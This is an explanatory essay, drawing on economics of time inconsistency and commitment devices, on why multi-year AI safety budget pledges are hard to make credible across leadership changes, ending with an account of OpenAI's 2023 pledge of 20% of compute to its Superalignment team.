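# Making multi-year AI safety budget commitments credible across changes of leadership and funding

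## Why a promise of future safety spending is hard to believe

AI safety is work on keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. The companies that build the most capable systems fund some of it, as do private donors and governments. Sometimes one of them makes a safety budget commitment, which is a promise to give safety work a stated amount of money, computing power or staff over more than one budget year. An annual budget requires little trust because the money is spent within months of the decision. A five-year commitment requires much more, because whoever announces it will face the same choice again every year and may have left the job by the third.

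It matters whether a company promises money, compute or staff. Money is easy to count, but a fixed sum buys less each year if researchers' salaries rise, and an accountant can relabel existing expenses as safety spending. Compute, the computing power a company uses to train, study and run AI models, is often a research team's scarcest resource, and OpenAI chose it for its 2023 pledge of 20%. Any percentage pledge also needs to specify the total it applies to, because compute owned on a given date is very different from compute used each year if a company keeps buying chips. Staff numbers are fairly easy for outsiders to check, but a company can meet a staff target by changing job titles.

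The people who need to believe the promise must act before the money is spent. A researcher may move country and spend years on work that only one company's computers can support. If she expects her team to lose its compute in the second year, she will refuse the job or ask for much higher pay. A regulator who believes the promise can give the company more freedom and send scarce inspectors elsewhere, while one who doubts it will want a binding rule. A rival company that believes the promise has less reason to fear that its own safety spending will put it behind, and may make a similar promise. A donor can pay to found an institute if they expect a government to cover its running costs, but would be foolish to do so otherwise.

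A commitment is credible when people believe it because they can see that whoever is in charge when it comes due will either have an interest in keeping it or have no choice. Sincerity is not part of this definition, because a leader can sincerely make a promise that nobody has good reason to believe.

### Time inconsistency

The standard account comes from macroeconomics. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) found that when the public can anticipate policy, a government that takes the best available action at every date does worse than one that follows a rule, even if everyone agrees on its aims and it knows exactly what its actions will do. Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, in which a plan that is best when announced is no longer best for the planner when it is time to carry it out.

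Their simplest example is a flood plain. A government that doesn't want houses built there announces that it will never pay for dams and levees. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they know that once the houses are standing, protecting them will be the sensible thing to do, so they build there anyway, and the army engineers then build the levees. Patents are closer to a safety budget, because the reward comes after the work. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but a government that did this would discourage future inventions.

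The algebra is short. In the two-period version the government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, the public makes decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well things turn out. The public looks ahead, so its first decision depends on the later policy as well as the earlier one; write X₁ and X₂ for the functions that give its two decisions. When the second period arrives, x₁ is history, and a government doing what is then best picks π₂ so that

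∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0.

A government planning from the start would add one more term to the left-hand side:

∂X₁/∂π₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁].

The extra term is the effect of expected future policy on what people do today, multiplied by the value of that change. The two plans agree only if this term is zero. For a safety promise, π₂ is the later spending and x₁ is the researcher's decision to take the job. The company announces the budget in advance only to influence that decision, so it no longer counts this effect once she signs.

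The plan can fail even though the government in the model weighs the entire future at each step. According to Kydland and Prescott, this is because no mechanism makes later policymakers consider how expectations of their choices affected people's earlier decisions. Policymakers need not be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, found it surprising that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, which one would expect to have nothing to disagree about. An AI company and its regulator do have conflicting interests, so their case should be harder. It is easier in one respect, because a recruit or a regulator can negotiate a guarantee that the company will keep its promise, while thousands of strangers on a flood plain cannot negotiate one with the government.

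Suppose, then, that a lab is thinking of announcing a safety budget. If recruits and regulators believe the announcement, it brings the lab 30, in people it could not otherwise hire and in regulatory trust. The spending comes later and costs 20. The research is worth 12 to the lab itself, through fewer failures and better products. (The units could be millions of dollars, and the numbers are invented.)

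| | Lab keeps the promise | Lab breaks the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders believe it | 30 − 20 + 12 = 22 | 30 |
| Outsiders do not believe it | −20 + 12 = −8 | 0 |

Making the promise and keeping it would net the lab 22, which is far better than making no promise. But the lab receives the 30 from recruits and regulators before it has to spend anything on safety. After that, keeping the promise means spending 20 on something worth 12, a loss of 8, so the lab breaks it. Recruits and regulators can foresee this, so they withhold the 30. The lab ends up with nothing, even though it wanted the deal and would have been willing to keep the promise when it made it.

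If breaking the promise carries a penalty above 8, keeping the promise is cheaper. Outsiders can see this, so the lab gets its 22 and never pays the penalty. A lab in this position should therefore want a penalty.

The penalty for breaking the promise must exceed the gap between what the spending costs and what it is worth to the lab. If the spending costs 20, a penalty just above 1 is enough when the research is worth 19 to the lab, but the penalty must exceed 20 when the research is worth nothing to it. Promises to pay for research that also improves the product are therefore the easiest to believe. Promises to pay for research that mostly benefits the rest of the world need a much larger penalty, and that research is presumably what most people have in mind when they ask for a safety budget.

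### Three reasons for breaking a promise

In the example, one leader stays in charge throughout, and the incentive to break the promise comes only from the order of events. That incentive can also grow. If customers start paying more for computing time, handing over the same chips may cost the lab 35 instead of 20, and keeping the promise then loses it 23. A penalty of 9, which was enough on the day of the announcement, is now too small. The remedy is a penalty that rises with the incentive to break the promise, such as one set at some multiple of the value of whatever the lab withholds.

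A successor, meaning whoever controls the budget later, poses a different problem. This could be a new chief executive, board, owner, donor or government. The successor may value the research at 2 where the predecessor valued it at 12, and may feel no embarrassment about breaking someone else's promise. A penalty on the person who made the promise doesn't deter the successor, so either the penalty has to fall on the organisation or the decision has to be outside the successor's control. Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration shifts people's expectations immediately, so the prospect of a new leader can weaken a promise while the current leader is still in office.

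A lab may run out of money before it can keep its promise. If it has $5 million left and has promised to spend $20 million on safety, it cannot do so, whatever it would lose by breaking the promise, and a fine would only leave it with less. Only money set aside earlier, while the lab still had it, helps in this case.

Outsiders will find these reasons hard to tell apart. A leader who has lost interest in safety research can always claim a lack of money, and a new leader can blame changed circumstances. If a commitment excuses one reason for failure, leaders who fail for other reasons therefore tend to claim the excused one.

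### Four ways of binding

A commitment device is an arrangement made now that makes breaking a promise later less attractive or impossible. In the classic treatment, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), the economist Thomas Schelling imagined a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants the seller to believe he will not go above $16,000. Simply saying so won't convince the seller, but the buyer could make an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. His claim is then true, because any higher price plus the forfeit would exceed $20,000. He can prove it by showing the seller the bet, so he gains by giving up an option.

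Schelling also notes that the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet. If everyone with an interest can join the negotiation, the bet gives the buyer no advantage. Schelling therefore suggests betting with a great many people, which makes the release expensive to arrange. The credibility of a safety budget commitment likewise depends partly on who could release the company from it and how easily.

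Reputation is the simplest device for making a promise credible, and the one most promises rely on. The company announces its budget publicly, and if it breaks the promise, it loses the trust of future recruits and regulators. Schelling points out that this works only if both the promise and the outcome are public. He gives the example of the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan, which said in 1950 that it would give larger allotments of aid to countries with sound policies and smaller ones to the rest. The threat had little influence because the agency had never fixed the base figures, and fixing them would have been a matter of judgement, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had added or subtracted anything. A pledge of some percentage of "our compute" can fail in the same way, and its vague wording also lets the company argue later that it kept the promise on some reading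 of it.

Schelling also advises cutting a large promise into small ones. Two parties who would not trust each other over a million dollars may manage it in small instalments, because each risks little at a time and can stop when the other does. If the lab splits its promise over three years, each year's trust is worth 10 to it and each year's spending loses it about 2.7 on balance. Cheating in the first year would save 2.7 but forfeit the 10 due in the second, so the lab has a reason to spend as promised. In the third year it has no later trust to lose. Outsiders foresee that breach and withhold their trust for the third year, which removes the lab's reason to keep its promise in the second year and, in turn, the first. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, mentions this unravelling in the work of Lester Telser, who avoids it by assuming that nobody knows when the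 dealings will end. Reputation therefore does less to support a pledge with a fixed final year than one that rolls forward, unless the company has other dealings that depend on its reputation.

A **legal duty** lets a court enforce the promise. Textbooks list the right to sue and the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Schelling explains that a corporation would want the second because nobody would otherwise lend to it or sign a contract with it. A legal duty also binds the company itself, so it outlasts the person who signed. But somebody must have both the standing and the wish to enforce it. If the only other party is a research team paid by the company, the company will easily get released from its promise.

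Long contracts also have gaps. Williamson quotes a clause from a thirty-two-year coal supply agreement in which the two sides acknowledge that omissions and later events may make the terms unfair. If one side complains, they have sixty days to agree on an adjustment before the matter goes to arbitration. AI research changes more in five years than the coal business does in thirty-two. A public rule can be simpler than a contract, and Kydland and Prescott wanted rules simple enough that any departure would be obvious. They also wanted rules to be slow to change, and suggested that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. A company could likewise delay any cut to its safety budget until two years after the decision. That would not stop a determined successor, but it would give staff and regulators time to respond.

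**Transfer of money** means that the company gives up something valuable in advance. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, compared this to exchanging hostages and argued that it matters most when one side must make an investment that has little use elsewhere. In the 1985 version of his model, a supplier must buy specialised equipment for a customer who might cancel. If a customer who cancels forfeits as much as the supplier would lose on the equipment, the supplier can safely go ahead and will charge less than it would without that security. A researcher who moves country to use one lab's compute is in the supplier's position. By the same logic, a lab that offers such security should be able to hire her for less.

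How much the lab must hand over depends on why it might break its promise. A bond of 9, forfeited on breach, is enough for the lab in the example, but not for a successor who sees no value in the research. It also doesn't help if the lab goes broke, because the research would still go unfunded. To guard against that, the lab must transfer the full 20 at the outset as ring-fenced money, which can be spent only on a stated purpose. This covers all three reasons for breaking a promise, but the lab then can't use the 20 for anything else, even if it badly needs the money.

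Someone who holds a hostage, meaning an asset pledged to back a promise, may be tempted to find an excuse to keep it. Williamson lists this risk as a drawback of hostages that fully compensate the holder. He mentions a regulatory commission as third-party protection for customers who pay a utility in advance. A safety bond would need a neutral holder for the same reason, probably not the research team that would receive the forfeited money.

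**Transfer of control** means that the lab keeps the money but gives someone else power over how it is spent. In one version of Schelling's house-purchase example, the buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot meet again for months, so the agent cannot offer more even if he wants to. A lab might let an independent trustee set the safety budget, or require an outside body to consent to any cut. The arrangement can bind a successor who cannot replace the trustee or change the trustee's powers, but it does not help if the lab runs out of money.

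### Elster's doubts about self-binding

All of this treats the promiser as someone who limits his own future choices. The idea goes back to the *Odyssey*, in which Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering for the rocks. The political theorist Jon Elster used the story as a model for rational self-restraint in a 1979 book. *Ulysses Revisited* (2009 online edition), a chapter from his later book on the subject, lists three reasons people bind themselves: passion, changing preferences and time inconsistency. It also lists their methods, which are removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, delaying it, or keeping themselves from knowing about it.

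In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to that later book, Elster (2000) credits the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip with changing his mind about politics. Seip had remarked that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster thinks this is too stark, but closer to the truth than his own earlier view of constitutions. He notes that Ulysses constrained his rowers as well as himself, by putting wax in their ears.

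Kydland and Prescott, by contrast, describe people who benefit from binding themselves. A majority of workers might rationally choose a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth, because secure owners save more and wages rise. The lab in the example is like these workers as long as the same people receive the 30 and pay the 20. If a founder gets the recruits and the goodwill but leaves the next chief executive to pay, Seip's description fits better.

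It is not always clear whether a later leader should honour an earlier safety budget commitment. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks his graduate students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, since the one who gave the order was calm but the one straining at the ropes has heard the song. In the *Odyssey* the answer is easy because everyone knows what the Sirens do. A chief executive who wants to cut a five-year-old safety budget may be yielding to commercial pressure, or may have learned that the research programme was a bad one. Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, separates strategic from non-strategic precommitment, and the usual picture of someone calm guarding against their own later impulses fits only some cases. A safety budget commitment is mostly strategic, since its purpose is to change what recruits and regulators do, and it can serve that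 purpose even if nobody involved ever acts on impulse. The calmness of the earlier decision is therefore a weak argument for holding a later leader to it. A better argument is that other people acted on the promise and would lose if it were broken.

Another worry is that whoever makes a commitment can also undo it. *Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis from York University in Canada, discusses this "non-bindingness" problem and the problem of binding others, and replies that whether a person is committed is often outside that person's control. This is true of only some budget commitments. A company cannot take back money it has irrevocably given to an independent trust, but its board can repeal a resolution at the next meeting.

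### The leader who cares

A leader who cares enough about safety will keep the promise without any of this machinery. If she values the research at 25 instead of 12, keeping the promise gains her 5 even after the 30 is in, so she needs no penalty. Williamson quotes Hobbes on the two things that can make people keep their word, fear of the consequences and pride in appearing not to break it. Hobbes called the second "a generosity too rarely found to be presumed on", though some leaders may have it.

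Outsiders, however, cannot see how much she values the research. A leader who values it at 12 would make the same announcement, because a believed promise is worth 30 to him even if he breaks it. If outsiders think the two kinds of leader are equally likely and respond with half the trust, worth 15, the sincere leader loses the other 15. A penalty above 8 for breaking the promise recovers that loss, because both kinds of leader will then keep the promise and outsiders can extend the full 30 without knowing which kind they are dealing with. She never incurs the penalty, since she would have kept her promise anyway.

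Williamson says that a hostage can screen people beforehand and bond them afterwards. With these numbers, the penalty only bonds. The less caring leader also accepts it, since 22 is still better than nothing, so acceptance does not show how much a leader cares. A penalty of 8 may also be too low in practice, because outsiders do not know how little a leader might value the research. If they suspect that a leader places no value on it, they should ask for a penalty above 20.

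When the penalty is that harsh, even a sincere leader has reason to hesitate, because her revenue might collapse and she would then face a heavy penalty for a breach she did everything to avoid. A refusal is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than it seems. A leader who turns down a harsh penalty may still accept one with an escape clause, which suspends the promise in stated circumstances, by a stated procedure and at a stated cost.

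## What a change of leader does to a promise

A leader may keep an expensive promise without any formal penalty, simply because the organisation will need people's trust again next year. How much that matters to her depends on how long she expects to stay. In the lab example, where the spending costs 20 and the research is worth 12, keeping the promise loses her 8. Suppose that a lab that keeps its word earns a further 3 a year in goodwill from recruits and regulators, starting next year, and that it loses this goodwill for good if it breaks the promise. She counts next year's gain at 0.9 of its value, the following year's at 0.9², and so on. If she expects to run the lab for ever, the goodwill is worth

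3 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 3 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 27,

so she pays the 8.

Few leaders can expect to stay for ever. Let s be her chance of staying in the job from one year to the next, and suppose that the lab's fortunes stop mattering to her on the day she leaves. Each year's 3 now counts only if she is still there to benefit, and the value of the goodwill falls to

3 × 0.9s / (1 − 0.9s).

| Chance of leaving each year | Value of continued trust to the leader | Does she keep a promise that costs her 8? |
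|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | Yes |
| 5% | 17.7 | Yes |
| 10% | 12.8 | Yes |
| 20% | 7.7 | No |
| 30% | 5.1 | No |
| 50% | 2.5 | No |

A leader breaks even on keeping the promise when her chance of leaving is about 19% a year. If her chance is one in five, she breaks the promise even though she can expect about five years in the job, counting the present one. She saves 8 by breaking it, but the lab loses 27. Her uncertain tenure has the same effect as raising the interest rate from 11% to 39%. A leader who has already announced that she will leave at the end of the year has no reason of this kind to keep her word, since s is zero.

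Turnover can be fast at AI companies. Both heads of the team for which OpenAI made its 2023 compute pledge had left within a year. But the calculation also points to a modest remedy. The leader ignores the goodwill that the lab will enjoy after she leaves, which is worth 19.3 when her chance of leaving is one in five. If she counted even 1.5% of it, she would keep the promise. Shares that she cannot sell until some years after her departure could have this effect. At a 50% chance of leaving, she would have to count about 23% of the goodwill, which would be hard to achieve through pay.

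### A successor with other aims

Suppose the leader leaves and her successor values the research at 4 instead of 12. The spending still costs 20, so he loses 16 by keeping the promise. The penalty for breaking it must therefore exceed 16, whereas a little over 8 was enough for her. Goodwill alone would be enough to make him keep the promise only if his own chance of leaving were about 6% a year or lower.

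A penalty of 10 would therefore look adequate on the day of the announcement and fail later. If the founder has a one-in-five chance of leaving each year, she has a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of still being in charge after five years. If whoever has replaced her by then is equally likely to value the research at 4 or at 12, the fifth year's spending has a 66% chance of happening. Even a recruit who trusts the founder completely would be right to treat the fifth year as much less certain than the first when deciding whether to move country. The lab has to set the penalty high enough to bind the least interested successor it might plausibly get.

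Some of the better evidence on how far new leaders change a budget comes from Swedish municipalities, where left-wing and right-wing parties replace one another under the same national rules. Pettersson Lidbom (1997), in *An Empirical Investigation of the Strategic Use of Debt*, summarises his companion study of these changes of power. When the right took over from the left, total spending fell by about 1.6% at once and by roughly 12% in the long run, and the reverse happened when the left took over. He compared each municipality with itself over time and controlled for nationwide changes. This rules out many other explanations, but not the possibility that voters elected the right because they had grown tired of high spending. The gap between the two figures suggests that a successor's first budget is a poor guide to what they will eventually do with an inherited promise.

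### Tying the successor's hands

A leader who expects such a successor can try to limit the successor's choices in advance. Economists have studied this mostly through government debt, because a government that borrows leaves the next one with less to spend.

In the model of Alesina and Tabellini (1987), in *A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy*, two parties agree about everything except what the government should buy. One wants only the first of two public goods and the other wants only the second. Neither can bind the other's taxes or spending, but each honours the debts it inherits. The party in office borrows until

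marginal gain from borrowing = δ × [P × marginal cost if re-elected + (1 − P) × marginal cost if not],

where P is its chance of re-election and δ is the factor by which it discounts the future. Debt has to be repaid through higher taxes and lower public spending. The higher taxes come whoever wins. The lower spending hurts the party only if it is re-elected, because otherwise the cuts fall on a good it has no use for. So the less likely a party is to win, the more it borrows. A planner who was sure of staying in office would balance the budget.

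The bias towards borrowing grows as the parties' tastes move further apart. It also grows if the law guarantees a minimum amount of each good. Without a guarantee, the first party would hesitate to leave a successor in debt, because he might cut its favourite good along with his own if he were short of money. Under a guarantee, the successor has already cut that good to the legal minimum, so the repayments have to come out of what he likes. A protected minimum for safety research could similarly encourage a departing chief executive to sign expensive long contracts, knowing that her successor would have to pay for them by cutting something else.

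*Why a Stubborn Conservative would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models two successive governments that disagree about how much to spend in total. A conservative government that expects a bigger-spending successor can cut taxes and borrow to leave that successor less room to spend. The eventual level of spending lies between what each government would have chosen if it had held power throughout. Pettersson Lidbom explains that taxes are then too low today and too high later, which damages the economy more than steady taxes would, and that the conservative government accepts this damage only if it is "stubborn", meaning that it puts more weight on getting the spending level it wants. A government that favours high spending instead leaves a surplus to encourage its thrifty successor to spend.

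A safety-minded chief executive can't protect her programme just by leaving plenty of cash in the bank, because her successor could use it to buy chips for a new product. Leaving cash works for the second government only because the model has a single thing to spend on. She and her successor disagree about what to spend money on, as in Alesina and Tabellini's model, so she needs either ring-fenced money or an obligation that he has to honour.

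Both models assume that successors repay debt. This is usually reasonable, since the lenders are outsiders who will object if they aren't paid. A safety pledge has no lender, so to make it work like debt, the leader would have to owe the money to somebody, for example through a grant agreement with a university or a lease of computing time that the lab cannot cancel.

A leader who spends early to bind her successor gives up flexibility. Suppose the research costs 20 and is worth 25 to her if it happens next year, but her successor would cancel it. Her team isn't ready, so rushing the research this year would reduce its value to 22. Rushing gains her 2 for certain, while waiting gains her 5 if she stays and nothing if she leaves, so waiting is better unless her chance of leaving is above 60%. In most years, then, a leader who spends early to bind her successor is wasting money, and the successor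 might have kept the programme anyway.

Pettersson Lidbom tested both models on 277 municipalities from 1974 to 1994, when elections were held every third year. His main analysis covers 1,628 cases in which the left or the right clearly held power. He could not observe how likely a government thought it was to lose, so he estimated this from how often power tended to shift between parties in each municipality. A right-wing government certain of defeat left about 15% more debt than one certain of staying, a difference of 1,654 kronor per head, or roughly $270 at the time. A left-wing government certain of defeat left about 11% less. This fits Persson and Svensson's model and counts against Alesina and Tabellini's, in which both sides should borrow more when they expect to lose.

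Pettersson Lidbom intended the estimate to be causal, and it is if the traits that make a municipality change hands often do not separately affect its debt. His statistical test showed no sign of such an effect, though he concedes that this assumption is a potential weakness. A simpler comparison using actual election results gave 577 kronor for right-wing governments, about a third as much. Four earlier studies using American or international data had found no systematic evidence of strategic borrowing. Moreover, his results contradict the model that more closely resembles a dispute over safety spending, so they give only limited reason to expect chief executives to protect their programmes in this way.

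### Reputations that outlast leaders

The turnover calculation assumes that a leader stops caring when she leaves and that the organisation has no memory. Several economists have explained how an organisation might still behave as if it had one long-lived leader.

Cremer (1986), in *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, relied on the fact that members usually leave one at a time. Suppose a committee of three runs a lab, with each member serving three years and one seat changing hands every year. Each year, every member can put 2 units of effort into defending the safety budget, and each member who does so brings a benefit of 1 to everyone on the committee, including himself. Nobody would do this for a single year, because he would put in 2 and get back 1, and a member in his last year won't do it for the same reason. But suppose the two newer members make the effort as long as their predecessors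 did, and everybody stops for good once one of them shirks. A newer member then puts in 2 and receives 2 in each of his first two years, and receives 2 for no effort in his last. If he shirks in his second year, he gains 1 immediately but loses the 2 he would have received the next year. He therefore makes the effort, and so do his successors, although nobody stays for more than three years.

If all three left together, the arrangement would unravel from the final year backwards, as a pledge with a fixed end date does. Cremer also showed that an organisation can do best by giving its hardest tasks to its youngest workers, who have the most to lose. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved more generally that almost any mutually beneficial arrangement can survive if members stay and overlap for long enough. By this logic, a board whose members'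 terms end in different years should protect a safety budget better than a chief executive who decides alone, and a takeover that replaces everyone at once is especially dangerous.

Laboratory tests have been discouraging. *Cooperation in an Overlapping Generations Experiment* (2001) had subjects play a simple game of this kind and write down strategies for it, and they failed to take advantage of the overlap. *An experiment on cooperation in ongoing organizations* (2018) compared two-person organisations that replaced one member at a time with others that replaced both together. Newcomers in the first kind responded to what had happened before they arrived, but not enough to raise cooperation much, and support for the theory was "at best weak". The researchers set the pattern of replacement, so a difference between the groups would have been good evidence that the pattern caused it. The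 theory may do better in companies, because real executives have more time to learn and much more at stake than laboratory subjects, but the evidence is too weak to justify relying on overlapping terms alone.

A different answer is to give the departing leader something to sell. This is the idea behind *Corporate culture and economic theory* (Kreps, 2011), a chapter that first appeared in 1990. According to *Kreps (1990)* (2010), a page of online study notes on the chapter, a seller buys a respected business name, trades under it for one period and then sells it to the next owner at the same price. Customers trust the name only as long as nobody has abused it. If an owner cheats them, the name is worthless when he tries to sell it, so he behaves honestly even though he will never meet those customers again. In the lab example, a leader who could sell the lab's good name when she left would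 count the whole 27, however soon she expected to leave, and would keep the promise.

A salaried chief executive cannot sell the company's name. Her closest substitute is a large holding of its shares, and the head of a charity or a government agency has nothing comparable. Anyone who buys the name must also expect it to be worth something to him, so outsiders must trust the lab rather than its founder. If researchers joined because of one person, her departure destroys the goodwill whether or not she kept her promises, and her successor has no goodwill to protect. Outsiders must also find out when somebody abuses the name.

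Outsiders often know only part of a leader's record. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) models outsiders who see each group member's record imperfectly, so they also judge the member by the group's past behavior. A new leader at a lab that has kept its promises therefore inherits some trust, which gives her something to lose. A bad reputation can persist in the same way. If the lab broke its last pledge, a new leader who intends to keep the next one gets less credit for doing so, which gives her less reason to follow through.

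A change of leader may also make cheating more attractive, because it gives the company an easy way to announce that things are different now. Business Record's *University Research* describes theoretical and experimental work in which companies were more likely to cheat if they knew they could reform and win back their reputation afterwards. The problem was worse when the owners managed the company themselves than when they employed separate managers. A founder whom nobody can dismiss has a longer horizon, which could help promises last, but these results suggest that her company may also give in more easily to short-term temptation.

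### Executives on their way in and out

The studies of real companies follow acquisitions, investment and research budgets, which are the closest available substitutes for safety spending.

Weisbach (1995), in *CEO Turnover and the Firm's Investment Decisions*, tracked what happened to large acquisitions when the buyer changed its chief executive. Around the time of the change, companies became more likely to sell acquisitions that had lost money or that the press considered failures. This was also true when the chief executive had simply retired. That makes it more plausible, though it doesn't prove, that the new leader caused the sale, since a board that dismisses a chief executive over a bad acquisition probably wants to sell the acquisition too.

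Pan, Wang and Weisbach (2016), in *CEO Investment Cycles*, found that the pattern extends well beyond failed acquisitions. Companies sell the most assets under a new chief executive, then gradually sell less and invest more until the next one arrives. The swings in investment were about as large as those caused by business cycles or by difficulty in raising money. These findings are correlational, since nobody assigned leaders to companies at random, but the evidence generally favoured the explanation that chief executives invest more, and less wisely, as they gain control over their boards.

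If that is right, some of what a new chief executive cancels deserved to be cancelled. A promise that fixes the safety budget but not the projects would let a successor drop a bad project without cutting the budget.

Spending can fall before a leader leaves. Dechow and Sloan (1991), in *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, found that companies in industries that depend on research and development spent less on it in a chief executive's final years. The cuts were smaller where the chief executive owned more of the company's stock. The turnover calculation predicts both results, but they are associations. A company may cut research and change its leader because its strategy is changing, although Dechow and Sloan found no sign that poor performance explained the cuts.

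A leader can also break a promise without leaving. *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal, 2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, and 80% said they would cut discretionary spending, such as research, advertising or maintenance, to meet an earnings target. More than half said they would delay a new project even if the company lost some value as a result. Survey answers show what people will admit to, not how often they do it or why, but it is hard to see why executives would exaggerate this habit. Safety research is similarly easy to cut, because its cost lowers this quarter's profit and its benefit comes years later, possibly under another leader. A successor can therefore break a safety promise to meet an earnings target, even with nothing against safety.

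### What became of companies' 2020 emissions targets

Corporate climate targets resemble safety pledges more than research budgets do, because the companies announced them publicly, years ahead, and mostly for other people's benefit. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) traced what happened to 1,041 companies that had set targets ending in 2020. It counted only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it bought.

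Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their target and 88 (8%) missed it. The other 320 (31%) stopped mentioning it and never disclosed the result. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of the airline Finnair. When 2020 came, Finnair's financial statements left out its 2020 target but included new ones for 2025 and 2045. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the vanished targets disappeared in 2020. Some companies had replaced an old target with a more ambitious one. But 63% of the companies would have missed their vanished target, among those where it set an absolute limit and Jiang and colleagues could work out the result.

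These figures show what happened but not why. Jiang and colleagues compared companies by industry, country and press coverage, among other things, but it would be more useful here to compare companies that had changed their chief executive with those that had not. A target that runs for several years often outlasts the person who set it, so some of the disappearances probably followed a change of leader, but the study doesn't show how many.

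It does give good evidence on whether breaking the promise had a price. Jiang and colleagues compared companies that missed their targets with companies that met them, before and after the results came out. They found no significant fall in share prices, in the tone of press coverage or in environmental ratings, and no significant change in shareholders' proposals. This design comes closer to a causal test than a simple comparison would, but companies did not miss their targets at random, and with 88 failures it could have overlooked a modest penalty. The original announcements, on the other hand, had been followed by better press coverage and better ratings. (Share prices hadn't moved then either, so investors may never have believed the targets.)

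In the lab example, outsiders foresee that the lab will break its promise, so they withhold the 30. Here the press and the rating agencies gave companies their share of the reward anyway, then failed to check whether they kept their promises. An AI company may be able to collect the same kind of reward for a safety pledge, and a new leader who inherits such a pledge would then lose very little by dropping it. The lack of consequences has not stopped companies from making promises. *Emission Impossible* (Tonello, 2026) reports that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025, and that many of these targets are at risk.

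Companies escaped a penalty partly because hardly anybody knew they had failed. Of the 78 failing companies whose sustainability reports Jiang and colleagues could find, 26 acknowledged the failure, and the press covered only three, all of which had admitted it themselves. For two of the three, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, share prices fell about 4% and 6% below their expected levels in the days around the article, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases cannot establish that the publicity caused the falls, but they suggest that a penalty is possible when people hear about a failure and that, as long as companies report on themselves, it will fall mainly on the honest ones. A successor who wants to drop a safety pledge therefore has reason to say nothing about it, unless somebody outside the company has the figures and a duty to publish them.

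## OpenAI's promise of 20% of its compute

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment. Its task was to work out how to align superintelligence, which means making AI much smarter than any human do what people intend. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) describes OpenAI's contribution twice. In the opening lines, OpenAI says it is starting the team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it says it is dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem of superintelligence alignment.

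Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who would lead the team, wrote the announcement. Sutskever was a cofounder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of the nonprofit board that controlled the company. Leike was the company's head of alignment. They gave themselves four years to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one and then use vast amounts of compute to scale up its work.

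They were also recruiting. The announcement urged machine learning experts who had never worked on alignment to switch to it, and Leike pointed out on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). Leopold Aschenbrenner, who contributed to the announcement, later said that the pledge had been key to recruiting many people. These recruits had to take the job before they could know whether OpenAI would provide the compute.

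### What the team received

The fullest early account is Kahn (2024), *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune article based on half a dozen anonymous sources familiar with the team's work. They said that OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. Instead, the team got a share of the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and this share never came close to 20%. Researchers could request extra "flex" compute for new projects between budget meetings, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned the team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and that others, including Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. The team published a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one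 source said that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

In November 2023 the board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the dismissal and told Altman about it. The staff rebelled, Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board. Kahn's sources said Sutskever never came back to work and had no further part in directing the team. Five of them said the compute problems got worse after the crisis, but another disputed this, saying the team had been short of compute from the start.

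OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned two days later. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". About ten months into the team's planned four years, OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company. Goldman (2024) cites a Bloomberg report that the team's work would become part of OpenAI's broader research.

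The wording of the pledge, the resignations, Leike's complaint and the closure of the team are all on the public record. The claims about refused requests and the size of the shortfall come from unnamed people, some of whom had probably fallen out with the company. But they had a good reason to stay anonymous, because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back shares that former employees had already earned if they criticised it. Altman said he hadn't known about this term and that OpenAI had never enforced it. OODA Loop relays a similar account from one member of the team, but that person could easily be one of Kahn's sources, so the account adds little evidence.

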